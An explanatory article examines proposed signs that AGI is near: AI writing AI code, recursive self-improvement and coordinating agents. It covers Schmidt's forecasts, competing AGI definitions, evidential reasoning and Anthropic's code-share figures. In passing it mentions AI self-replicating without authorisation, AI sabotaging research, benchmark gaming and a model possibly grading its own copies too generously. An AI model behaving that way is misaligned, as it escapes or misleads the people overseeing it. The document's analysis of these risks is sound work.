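# Signs that artificial general intelligence is near: AI writing its own code, recursive self-improvement, and agents coordinating with agents

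## The signs, who proposed them, and what AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers have no agreed test for it, so people who want to judge how close it is look for signs, which are behaviours of present AI systems that they argue appear when AGI is near. Technologists and company leaders mostly name four. The first is that AI writes the code of AI systems. The second is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself and each improved system is better at making the next improvement. The third is that many copies of one model pool their work. The fourth is that agents coordinate with other agents. Agents are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser.

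### The San Francisco Consensus

The best-known statement of these signs comes from Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011 and now advises governments on AI. He calls it the San Francisco Consensus because, he jokes, everyone who believes it lives there. He laid it out at a summit in Washington on April 10, 2025, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. In a transcript, *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore*, he predicted that within one year AI would replace "the vast majority of programmers" and do mathematics as well as the best graduate students. He treated AI self-improvement as already under way because, by his account, computers were writing 10 to 20% of the code in the research programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic. He expected AGI within three to five years and superintelligence, which he described as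 computers smarter than all humans together, within six.

In Paris that July, Schmidt treated agents as a separate step on the way to AGI. Sadki (2025), in *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*, records his example: one agent finds a building lot, another works out the rules, another designs the house and picks the contractor, and a last one sues the contractor when the house does not work. Schmidt said every business and government runs on such workflows, and he expected agents to spread through them before AGI.

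He has since restated the forecast several times. He published the essay *The San Francisco Consensus* in December 2025 and spoke at Harvard the same month. The Harvard Crimson covered the event in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*. He returned to the subject in a March 2026 interview, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed.

| Statement | Recursive self-improvement | AGI | Superintelligence |
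|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, Washington | Under way | 3 to 5 years (2028 to 2030) | Within 6 years (by 2031) |
| December 2025, essay | No date | No date | 2 to 5 years (2027 to 2030) |
| December 2025, Harvard | "Not true today"; within 4 years (by 2029) | No date | No date |
| March 2026, interview | "Not happening yet" | No date | 2 to 3 years (2028 to 2029) |

The latest date for superintelligence thus moved forward by about two years, while Schmidt went from saying that self-improvement had begun to saying that it had not, because he had changed what he meant by the term. In April 2025 it covered a lab whose models wrote a tenth or a fifth of its research code. In March 2026 he reserved it for a system that one could tell to start, learn everything, discover things and report back, and he said, "That query doesn't work yet." He had just spent a week reviewing research on the question,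 and he described the existing laboratory results as limited cases, close to demonstrations. The labs have released several generations of models since he said this.

The year covered by the one-year forecast about programmers has passed. AI took over much of the writing of code without replacing most of the people who used to write it. Schmidt's March 2026 interview gives a fair measure of the outcome. A programmer at a startup he works with writes a specification and a test, starts the system at seven in the evening and goes to bed, and the system finishes at about four in the morning. Schmidt estimated that the same work would once have taken ten Google programmers six months. Yet the programmer still has a job, and Schmidt expects the very best programmers to become more valuable.

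Schmidt said in Paris, "It's not necessarily true that the consensus is true." In the essay he writes that some leading thinkers doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to AGI at all, and that many Europeans are more sceptical about the pace. He also writes that Silicon Valley was badly overoptimistic in the 2000s about the social effects of the internet.

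### Signs of danger

In a TED interview, *The AI Revolution Is Underhyped* (2025), recorded the day after the Washington speech, Schmidt also listed conditions under which people should consider switching AI agents off. BriefRead's summary of the same title gives three: recursive self-improvement, direct access to weapons, and self-replication without authorisation. He added the example of agents that develop their own computer language.

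Access to weapons and unauthorised copying have no real connection with general intelligence, so this is not another list of signs of AGI, even though both lists include self-improvement. A computer worm copies itself without permission and a missile's guidance system has direct access to a weapon, but neither could summarise a newspaper article. Conversely, a system could match a capable human at every kind of office work while running on a locked-down machine with no weapons and no means of copying itself.

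Self-improvement is on the switch-off list because Schmidt worries about control. He told ABC News in December 2024 that when a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it" (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). A fairly narrow system that rewrote itself faster than people could check the changes would justify that worry, however far it was from AGI.

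### Other leaders, and "the singularity"

Other prominent people in AI point to the same behaviours. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that people might soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026), Anthropic says that its model Claude already helps build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has pointed to startups in which two or three founders direct an enormous fleet of agents. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports him saying that nothing on that scale was possible a year earlier.

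Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, calls recursive self-improvement the core investment thesis behind the industry's capital spending. *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, a Chinese-language report by 鲍, adds that Sekhon thinks current technology is far from the full process, and that AI revenue does not yet support the spending. Many of the people who expect self-improvement soon have committed very large sums on the assumption that it will come. This does not make them wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from people with nothing at stake.

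During 2026 several of these leaders began to use a stronger word, "singularity". "We're now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on a podcast in late July (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Axios reported that Elon Musk, who had argued the same since January, repeated the claim at about that time: "We are in the Singularity." DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis placed humanity only in the singularity's "foothills".

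It is hard to pin down what Altman and Musk are claiming when they speak of the singularity. ABC News describes it as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, describes it as the point where AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it. Technology could meet the first description years before the second. Altman himself uses the word loosely. On December 6, 2026, over four months after declaring that the singularity was here, he said that "we are on the eve of the singularity". Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. Altman and Musk see models before the public does, so their confidence is some evidence, but no observation could show either of them to be wrong. Axios, in the article that reported their remarks, judged that the industry had yet to achieve full recursive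 self-improvement, because humans still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

In December Altman also asked for "common limits" on how fast and how far self-improvement may go, and said he regretted reaching this conclusion, as someone who is by nature an accelerationist. Like Schmidt, he treats self-improvement as both a milestone and a hazard.

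### Competing definitions of AGI

What counts as a sign that AGI is near depends on what AGI means, and the term has many definitions. *Position*, a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues that is better known by its subtitle, "Levels of AGI", compares nine. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, which leaves open which tasks and which people. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition measures ability by economic value, but it leaves out abilities without a clear price and seems to require that somebody deploy the system. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants flexibility and reliability comparable to a human's, and proposed five tasks as a check. One is to write a bug-free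 program of 10,000 lines and another is to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a system without a body would fail even if it did all desk work.

Morris and colleagues measure progress toward AGI on a scale rather than by a single threshold. They rate a system on generality (how wide a range of non-physical tasks it can do, including learning new skills) and on performance compared with adults who already have the relevant skill. For instance, they compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

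| Level of general AI | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman (artificial superintelligence) | Better than all humans |

On this scale, "Competent" comes closest to most of the older definitions, including Legg's, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is nearer to "Exceptional". A system's level depends on what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that placing a system on the scale with confidence requires a standard set of tasks, which they did not supply.

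Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to fill that gap in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and break this down into ten abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability is worth 10%, and a system reaches AGI at 100%. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored a little under 60%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Others can check and dispute these scores, though the choice of abilities and weights is debatable.

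Researchers classified the chatbots of 2023, such as GPT-4 and the first versions of Claude, differently because they defined AGI differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, both AI researchers, argued that year that these systems already were AGI. They took generality to be the key property, and the chatbots could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages and pick up a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues put the same systems on the lowest level of their scale, "Emerging", because the chatbots were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. The two sides disagreed about whether breadth without reliability is enough for AGI, not about what the chatbots could do.

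AI has since become much better at mathematics. Axios reported that by August 2026 OpenAI's Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. That is far beyond "Competent" in one field, but it does not by itself settle the level of the whole system, because the scale requires a system to perform at a given level on most tasks.

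### Superintelligence

Superintelligence is a more demanding standard than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every field of interest. Fortune (2025) quotes this definition alongside Schmidt's, "intelligence beyond the sum of all humans". Outperforming every individual human, which is enough for Morris and colleagues' top level, is much easier than outperforming all of humanity working together. In Paris, Schmidt also proposed testing for superintelligence by whether a system can prove something we know to be true with a proof that no human can understand.

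Forecasters do not use "AGI" and "superintelligence" consistently. In his Washington speech, Schmidt describes AGI as being as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer, thinker and politician, far above the median professional who sets the bar for "Competent". In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes of superintelligence by 2030, which he describes as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Schmidt's AGI "within three to five years" and Patel's superintelligence are therefore roughly the same forecast, and both go well beyond matching capable humans.

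### Part, cause or forerunner

People who call a behaviour a sign of AGI may mean that it is part of AGI, that it will cause AGI, or merely that it tends to appear shortly before AGI. These claims need different evidence, and speakers often switch between them.

Whether a behaviour is part of AGI depends on the definition. AI research is cognitive work and well paid, so being unable to do it would count against a system under Legg's definition or OpenAI's. Writing a long program is one of Marcus's five tasks. None of the four signs is among the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues. Even a behaviour that is part of AGI may be weak evidence that a system has the rest. In their table's column for narrow systems, Morris and colleagues rate Deep Blue, the chess computer, as "Exceptional" and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as "Superhuman", though neither was anywhere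 near general.

Patel thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He argues that automated research would then produce so much progress in one year that expert-level AI in every field would soon follow. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". On this view, the first system only has to be good at AI research, and generality comes later, from what it builds. One can accept that AI now speeds up AI research and still doubt that the extra speed leads to competence in everything else.

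The forerunner claim is the most modest. Sekhon makes one when he calls the use of AI models to help design parts of other models a precursor of self-improvement, and compares it to using steam engines to build the next steam engines. The spread of agents through businesses is also at best a forerunner of AGI. It depends on law, cost and trust as much as on ability, which is why Morris and colleagues keep deployment out of their definition. Sailors can treat a falling barometer as a forerunner of storms because they have seen many storms. Nobody has yet seen AGI arrive, so a forerunner claim about it has to rest on an argument about parts or causes.

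The order of events is also in doubt. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) gives the then-common view that machines would reach AGI before beginning cycles of self-improvement. In a Harvard talk before his March 2026 account, excerpted in *Eric Schmidt on recursive self improvement*, Schmidt said computers would start talking to each other some years after AGI. In the March 2026 account, agents are already combining and AGI is still to come. If the older order were right, coordinating agents would be evidence that AGI had already arrived, which Schmidt does not believe.

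## What makes an observation good evidence that AGI is near

An observation is evidence that AGI is near only if it is more likely to occur when AGI is near than when it is not. The likelihood ratio measures this as the probability of the observation if AGI is near divided by its probability if AGI is not near. If the ratio is 1, the observation should not change anyone's estimate of the chance that AGI is near.

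Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts with a 20% chance that AGI is near, meaning within five years. Out of 100 worlds that look like ours so far, AGI is then near in 20. A common sign appears in 90% of those 20 worlds and in 60% of the other 80, which makes 18 worlds and 48 worlds. AGI is near in 18 of the 66 worlds with the sign, so someone who sees it should raise the estimate to about 27%. A rare sign appears in 50% of the worlds where AGI is near and in 5% of the others, which makes 10 worlds and 4 worlds. Someone who sees it should raise the estimate to 10 in 14, or about 71%.

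| Invented sign | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate if the sign appears | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| Rare | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 71% | 12% |

Working in odds gives the same answers faster. The starting odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. For the rare sign, the new odds are 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71%.

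A sign that would often appear whether or not AGI is near is weak evidence, even if it nearly always appears when AGI is near. People who propose signs usually explain why AGI would come with them and seldom ask how often they would appear anyway. The absence of such a sign is stronger evidence that AGI is far off. If AI could not write code at all, that would be a good reason to think AGI was far off, but it does not follow that AI writing code is a good reason to think AGI is close.

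Several weak signs can add up to stronger evidence, but only if they are independent. This means that someone who already knew whether AGI was near would learn nothing about one sign from seeing another. Four independent signs with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise the estimate from 20% to about 56%. If all four appeared simply because models had become better at programming, they would be closer to one sign counted four times, and the estimate should rise only to about 27%.

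There are no past cases of AGI to count, so any likelihood ratio for a sign that it is near is a judgement. Writing the ratio down is still useful because it requires estimating how likely the sign would be if AGI were decades away.

### Four more tests

A sign with a high likelihood ratio can still be useless if it comes too late. In 2020, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni proposed several warning signs, which he called "canaries". According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, they included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test. He left out the full Turing test because he thought a machine would pass it too late for it to serve as a warning.

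In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a more systematic way to find early signs. Experts list the abilities AI still lacks and map which abilities depend on which others. The canaries are the abilities that many others depend on. To illustrate the method, the two researchers interviewed 25 experts and drew the map themselves. They identified three candidates: representing abstract concepts separately so that a system can recombine them, storing and reusing memories flexibly, and reasoning about things that are not visible, such as other people's intentions. None of the four signs that technologists usually name is among them. One of the candidates, flexible memory, was still a clear weakness of GPT-5 in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

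Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method assumes a delay between a canary and what follows it, and that some canaries might make the rest possible very quickly. They prefer false alarms to missed warnings, so they would set a low threshold for calling something a canary. A low threshold gives earlier warning but lowers the likelihood ratio, because it includes more signs that would have appeared even if AGI were not near.

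A sign also needs a precise definition, or people will disagree about whether it has appeared. For example, self-improvement is already happening under one of Schmidt's two meanings but is still in the future under the other. But a more precise sign can also be less informative. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked about "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a large response. A forecasting researcher told them, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for. "AI improves itself" is close to what people worry about but hard to test. It is easy to test whether a system scores 90% on a particular benchmark, a standard set of test questions, but a system could reach that score without being able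 to improve anything.

The fourth test is whether a sign remains good evidence once people have a reason to produce it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, describe how this has happened to AI benchmarks. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, compared with about 90% for human experts, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Other researchers then found that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which raised the suspicion that its training data had included the questions. In 2025 Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a popular leaderboard and released a substantially different version to the public.

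Narrow tests are the easiest to game. Winograd schemas, for example, are short puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence…"* argued that their fixed format makes them easier to game than a conversation with an expert who is trying to expose the machine. Gaming makes a sign more likely to appear when AGI is not near, which weakens it as evidence. This can happen to any number that companies like to advertise, including the share of their code that AI writes.

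Finally, people outside the AI companies have to be able to see the sign. Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that outsiders would. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models internal if they can do AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected secrecy usually argued that a release would help competitors and that the company could make better use of the computing power in its own research. Those who disagreed pointed out that companies need revenue and investors, that employees leak information, and that AI companies like to boast.

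### The fire alarm argument

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the best-known case against waiting for a sign. It starts with an experiment, published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people in a group hold back because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

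He argues that AGI will have no such alarm. There may be smoke, but "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". One of his reasons is that even the people closest to a breakthrough have failed to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People further away have less chance of predicting a breakthrough, because its date depends on what the best-informed team knows, not what the average researcher knows.

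Yudkowsky also thinks that most forecasts of AGI do not rest on any model of progress. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cites a survey of 352 researchers. Those asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 44 years, while those asked a nearly equivalent question about every occupation gave a 50% chance only within 121 years. Readers of the essay pointed out that the second group had first been asked to give dates for a series of individual occupations, which may have pushed their final date back.

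Another reader gave a simple model of how an event can arrive without warning even if nobody reasons badly. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up expects to need 20 rolls, and still expects 20 more just before the 1 appears. If AGI depends on a single unpredictable discovery, no sign will precede it. If it depends on things that build up steadily, such as computing power and the gains that come from it, signs can give warning. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power among the most robust signals available, but add that computing power may not be sufficient. Nobody knows how many discoveries are still missing, so the die model could still apply.

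Grace (2021), who also led the survey, replied that fire alarms rarely work the way Yudkowsky describes, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. She thinks people usually start taking a danger seriously because evidence builds up, discussion grows, and a few speak up early despite the embarrassment. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the forum version of her essay, answered that alarms are rare because somebody has to pay to set them up, and that their absence is the problem.

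Events since 2017 support part of each view. Yudkowsky imagined that shortly before AGI arrived, sceptics would still object that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a sensible conversation. AI now does both, and large language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND review, which its human authors then checked and revised. Yet experts still disagree, and Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organisation reach very different conclusions from the same data. But Yudkowsky also expected that, until the signs were blatant, people would find it hard to say in public that AGI was even ten years away. Company leaders now openly say three to five years, and in large surveys the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer in one year, to 2047. This large shift in opinion happened without an alarm, much as Grace described.

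One remedy is to ask people in advance what they would treat as an alarm, as a reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested. Field and colleagues did so when they asked researchers what would change their minds. The most common answer, coding ability, came up only eight times. Five answers were demonstrations, such as success in mathematics competitions or the discovery of a new algorithm. AI has since gone well beyond competition mathematics, and people still disagree about AGI.

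### Chess, Go and the Turing test

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, lists chess, Go and the Turing test among the achievements that many people once thought would show that AGI was imminent. Machines have since managed all three, but few people took any of them as a sign that AGI was near. Either these achievements were bad markers, or people raised their standards once machines met them.

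Chess was a bad marker. Some people had thought that a machine would need something like general intelligence to become world champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing except play chess. Its win showed that a computer can play at the highest level without general methods. Anyone who lowered the likelihood ratio for chess after learning how Deep Blue worked was correcting a mistake.

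Yudkowsky explains why we should expect such mistakes. People do not know in advance how much intelligence a task requires, or how easily a machine can do without it. The first impressive tasks that machines manage will therefore tend to be the ones whose difficulty people overestimated most. This applies to any early success, including programming.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a harder case because its learning methods had much wider uses than Deep Blue's. Yudkowsky saw the result more as evidence of how far those methods could go than as evidence that Go was easy, and he asked whether it might be a sign of AGI within ten years. He answered that one could know this only by watching a thousand Earths go through the same events. Ten years later, in 2026, no system met the stricter definitions of AGI, but some were far more general than any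 in 2016. AlphaGo's win probably deserved a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1, which is far less weight than it got from people who called it the last step before AGI, and more than it got from those who dismissed Go as another board game.

The charge of moving goalposts is strongest for the Turing test. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange written messages with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart. He meant this as a test of intelligence, and for decades people treated it as one. Etzioni still thought in 2020 that a machine would pass it too late for the result to serve as a warning. Then chatbots began to pass versions of it, and most people lost interest. This was partly fair, because a five-minute chat with an untrained judge is a much easier test than an hour with an expert, and critics had long complained that simple programs could fool careless judges. But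 some people who had relied on the test hadn't raised these objections before chatbots passed it, and just stopped mentioning it afterward.

Discounting a milestone after a machine reaches it is fair, rather than moving the goalposts, if the critic raised the objection beforehand or can point to something in how the machine succeeded that makes the result less impressive. In turn, someone who was sure that success at chess, and then at Go, would signal AGI should be less sure about the next marker.

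### Proposals for measuring the automation of AI research

AI companies do most of their research in private, so several groups have proposed that the companies measure and report how much of it AI does. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasters have no real-time indicators to warn them early of rapid gains in capability. They propose that companies track how many experiments AI agents run and how long the experiments last, what share of code changes and experiments the agents produce, how often the agents make errors, and what kinds of research problems people delegate to them. A dashboard would combine these figures with test results and measures of how quickly AI in general is advancing.

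The companies hold most of this data because it comes from their own code repositories, productivity figures and research logs. Publishing it could help competitors, attract regulators or damage a company's reputation, so no company wants to go first. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies agree on a standard format now and later share the figures, or totals drawn from them, with regulators or a trusted consortium. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that policymakers lack reliable information about automated AI research and depend too much on what companies choose to disclose.

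*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal, with 14 metrics. Some track whether people can still supervise the work, for instance by counting AI systems' attempts to sabotage it. Others track how much of the research AI does. The table lists seven of these, each with an ordinary cause that could produce the same change while AGI was still far off.

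| Metric | Change that would suggest more automation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Rises | Chips become more expensive |
| Number of AI researchers | Falls | The company cuts its budget |
| How the company divides its computing power | More goes to running models internally | The company tests its models more |
| How researchers spend their time | Less coding, more checking | Projects reach a different stage |
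| AI's part in major research decisions | Grows | Managers consult AI but seldom rely on it |
| Actions that AI may take without human approval | Increase | The company accepts more risk |
| Computing power needed for a given test score | Falls faster | Human researchers find better methods |

Most of these changes have other possible causes, so no single metric is strong evidence by itself. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If a company's computing costs rose while its research staff shrank and its models improved faster, the combination would be harder to explain by other causes than any one of those changes alone. The researchers think outsiders could already estimate staff numbers and computing use from public sources. For more sensitive figures, such as AI's part in major decisions, they suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps as totals for the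 whole industry.

Even good figures would not settle how high is too high. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises this objection to the proposal by Chan and colleagues, and notes that some of the measures, such as reviews of past defects, show a problem only after it has happened. Sarma and colleagues write that if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research, people who expect AGI to take a long time would have to revise their assumptions. But they also warn against using such figures to trigger a fixed response, because AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks that researchers designed to last for years, and no single event changed policy much. They add that companies may need to automate more of their research just to keep progress at its present pace. In that case, AI could be doing well over half of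 the work without AGI being any closer than the old trend implied.

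## AI writing the code of AI systems

AI writing the code of AI systems, the first of the four signs, covers four activities that differ greatly in what they imply about AGI. Companies usually report a code share, the fraction of their new code that AI wrote. This figure combines some of these activities and leaves one out.

| What the AI does | Example | Does the code share count it? |
|---|---|---|
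| Writes code of any kind | A page of an online shop | Yes |
| Writes code used in building AI | A program that prepares training data | Yes, mixed in with the company's other code |
| Writes the tool it runs in | Part of a coding agent's software | Yes, mixed in with the company's other code |
| Changes its own trained parameters | An AI adjusting the numbers that make it up | No |

Much of an AI company's code runs websites, phone apps and billing, and has little to do with making AI smarter. If AI wrote 80% of the company's code, it did not necessarily write 80% of the software that trains new models.

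The tool an AI runs in is ordinary software too. It passes the model's requests to a code editor or a command line and returns the results. A better tool can make an agent faster or more reliable without any change to the model.

A model's parameters are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A training program, not a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them little by little as it processes enormous amounts of data. The share of code written by AI counts only lines of program text, so it leaves out parameters. If AI wrote all of a company's training software, the share for that software would be 100%, but the model that wrote it would be unchanged, and any benefit would go to the next model. Training already changed models' parameters when people wrote all the code.

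### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), gives the fullest figures. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into the main version of its software. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that can edit files and run programs, in February 2025.

Engineers also merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. Elsewhere Anthropic uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline for the eightfold increase, but 2024 makes more sense because output was already rising in 2025.

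An engineer who merged 100 lines of code a day in 2024, nearly all typed by hand, would merge 800 a day at today's eightfold output. Claude's 80% share would be 640 lines, several times what the engineer ever wrote, so much of it must be code that nobody would have written otherwise. For example, in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years.

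Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". One reason is that the added lines can be tests, which are useful but don't add functions to a program. In May 2025 Microsoft began a trial of GitHub's Copilot coding agent on the core software of .NET, its programming platform. About two-thirds of the lines that the agent added over ten months were tests, according to a summary by daily.dev.

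### How well the code works

Anthropic found that on the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure one responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two or three days.

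Another copy of Claude judges success by reading the session and checking whether the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A model may grade copies of itself too generously, so the 76% could be too high. That bias less easily explains the rise of 50 percentage points, unless it also grew. Part of the rise could come from engineers learning which tasks to hand over and how to describe them. In Microsoft's trial, better setup instructions alone raised the agent's success rate from 42% to about 71%.

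Code that works can still be hard for the next engineer to understand, and Anthropic relies on its staff's opinion to judge this. Many of them thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. The company also has Claude check every proposed code change for defects. When it ran this check on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its chatbot's website.

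### Why the shares differ

Anthropic's leaders have publicly said that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, while the company's measured figure is "more than 80%". The leaders' figure includes scripts and experimental code, much of which engineers use once and throw away. The measured figure covers only lines that reach the company's working software and that the company can trace to Claude through its records. Those records have gaps, and some of the remaining lines come from older code-generation tools.

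In a hypothetical batch of 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 82, an automatic tool produced 9, and people typed 9. Claude's share is 82% of all the lines, but about 90% of the lines written by either Claude or a person. Excluding the tool's lines raises the figure by eight points without any change in how people work.

Google has also produced very different figures by counting in different ways. In June 2024 its researchers reported that AI completed about half of all code characters. They compared characters in accepted AI suggestions with characters typed by hand, and left out pasted text. That October its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. OpenAI instead reported adoption, announcing in October 2025 that nearly all its engineers used its coding agent, Codex, and that they merged 70%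 more pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before they join the main program) each week. All these figures predate the agents of 2026, and none is comparable with Anthropic's 80%.

In April 2025, Schmidt put the share of code written by AI at OpenAI and Anthropic at 10 to 20%, but he didn't say how he counted it. Anthropic's own measure was in the low single digits two months earlier, so either the share was rising very quickly or he was counting more loosely.

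### Amodei's forecast

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He said it might write essentially all code within twelve months. Whether he was right depends on which code he meant.

| Code counted | Evidence | 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| All new code in the world | Nobody measures it | Almost certainly not |
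| Code merged at Anthropic | More than 80% in May 2026 | Very unlikely |
| All code at Anthropic, including scripts and experiments | Leaders' estimate of 90% or more | Possible, but without a published measurement |

Amodei did not limit his forecast to his own company, so it most naturally refers to all code, and on that reading he was wrong. Anthropic had early access to its own models and every reason to use them. If it could show only "more than 80%" eight months after the deadline, AI was surely not writing 90% of the code elsewhere before the deadline.

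He predicted the direction much more accurately than the timing. In early 2025, when the share was in the low single digits, 90% sounded absurd, but fifteen months later Anthropic was most of the way there. For Anthropic, dismissing the forecast as hype would have been a larger error than believing it and adding a year.

### Two large rewrites

Two projects from 2026 show in more detail how people and AI divide the work. In both, AI translated a large program into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Both programs are tools that AI agents run in.

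The first is Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, including Claude Code. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He thinks that without the model, the translation would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, and that the team would never have done it.

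Sumner made the main decisions. He chose to translate the whole program at once and to keep the new code as close to the old as possible. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Claude then wrote the code, with up to 64 copies working at once. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others looked for mistakes. These reviewers saw only the proposed change, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong.

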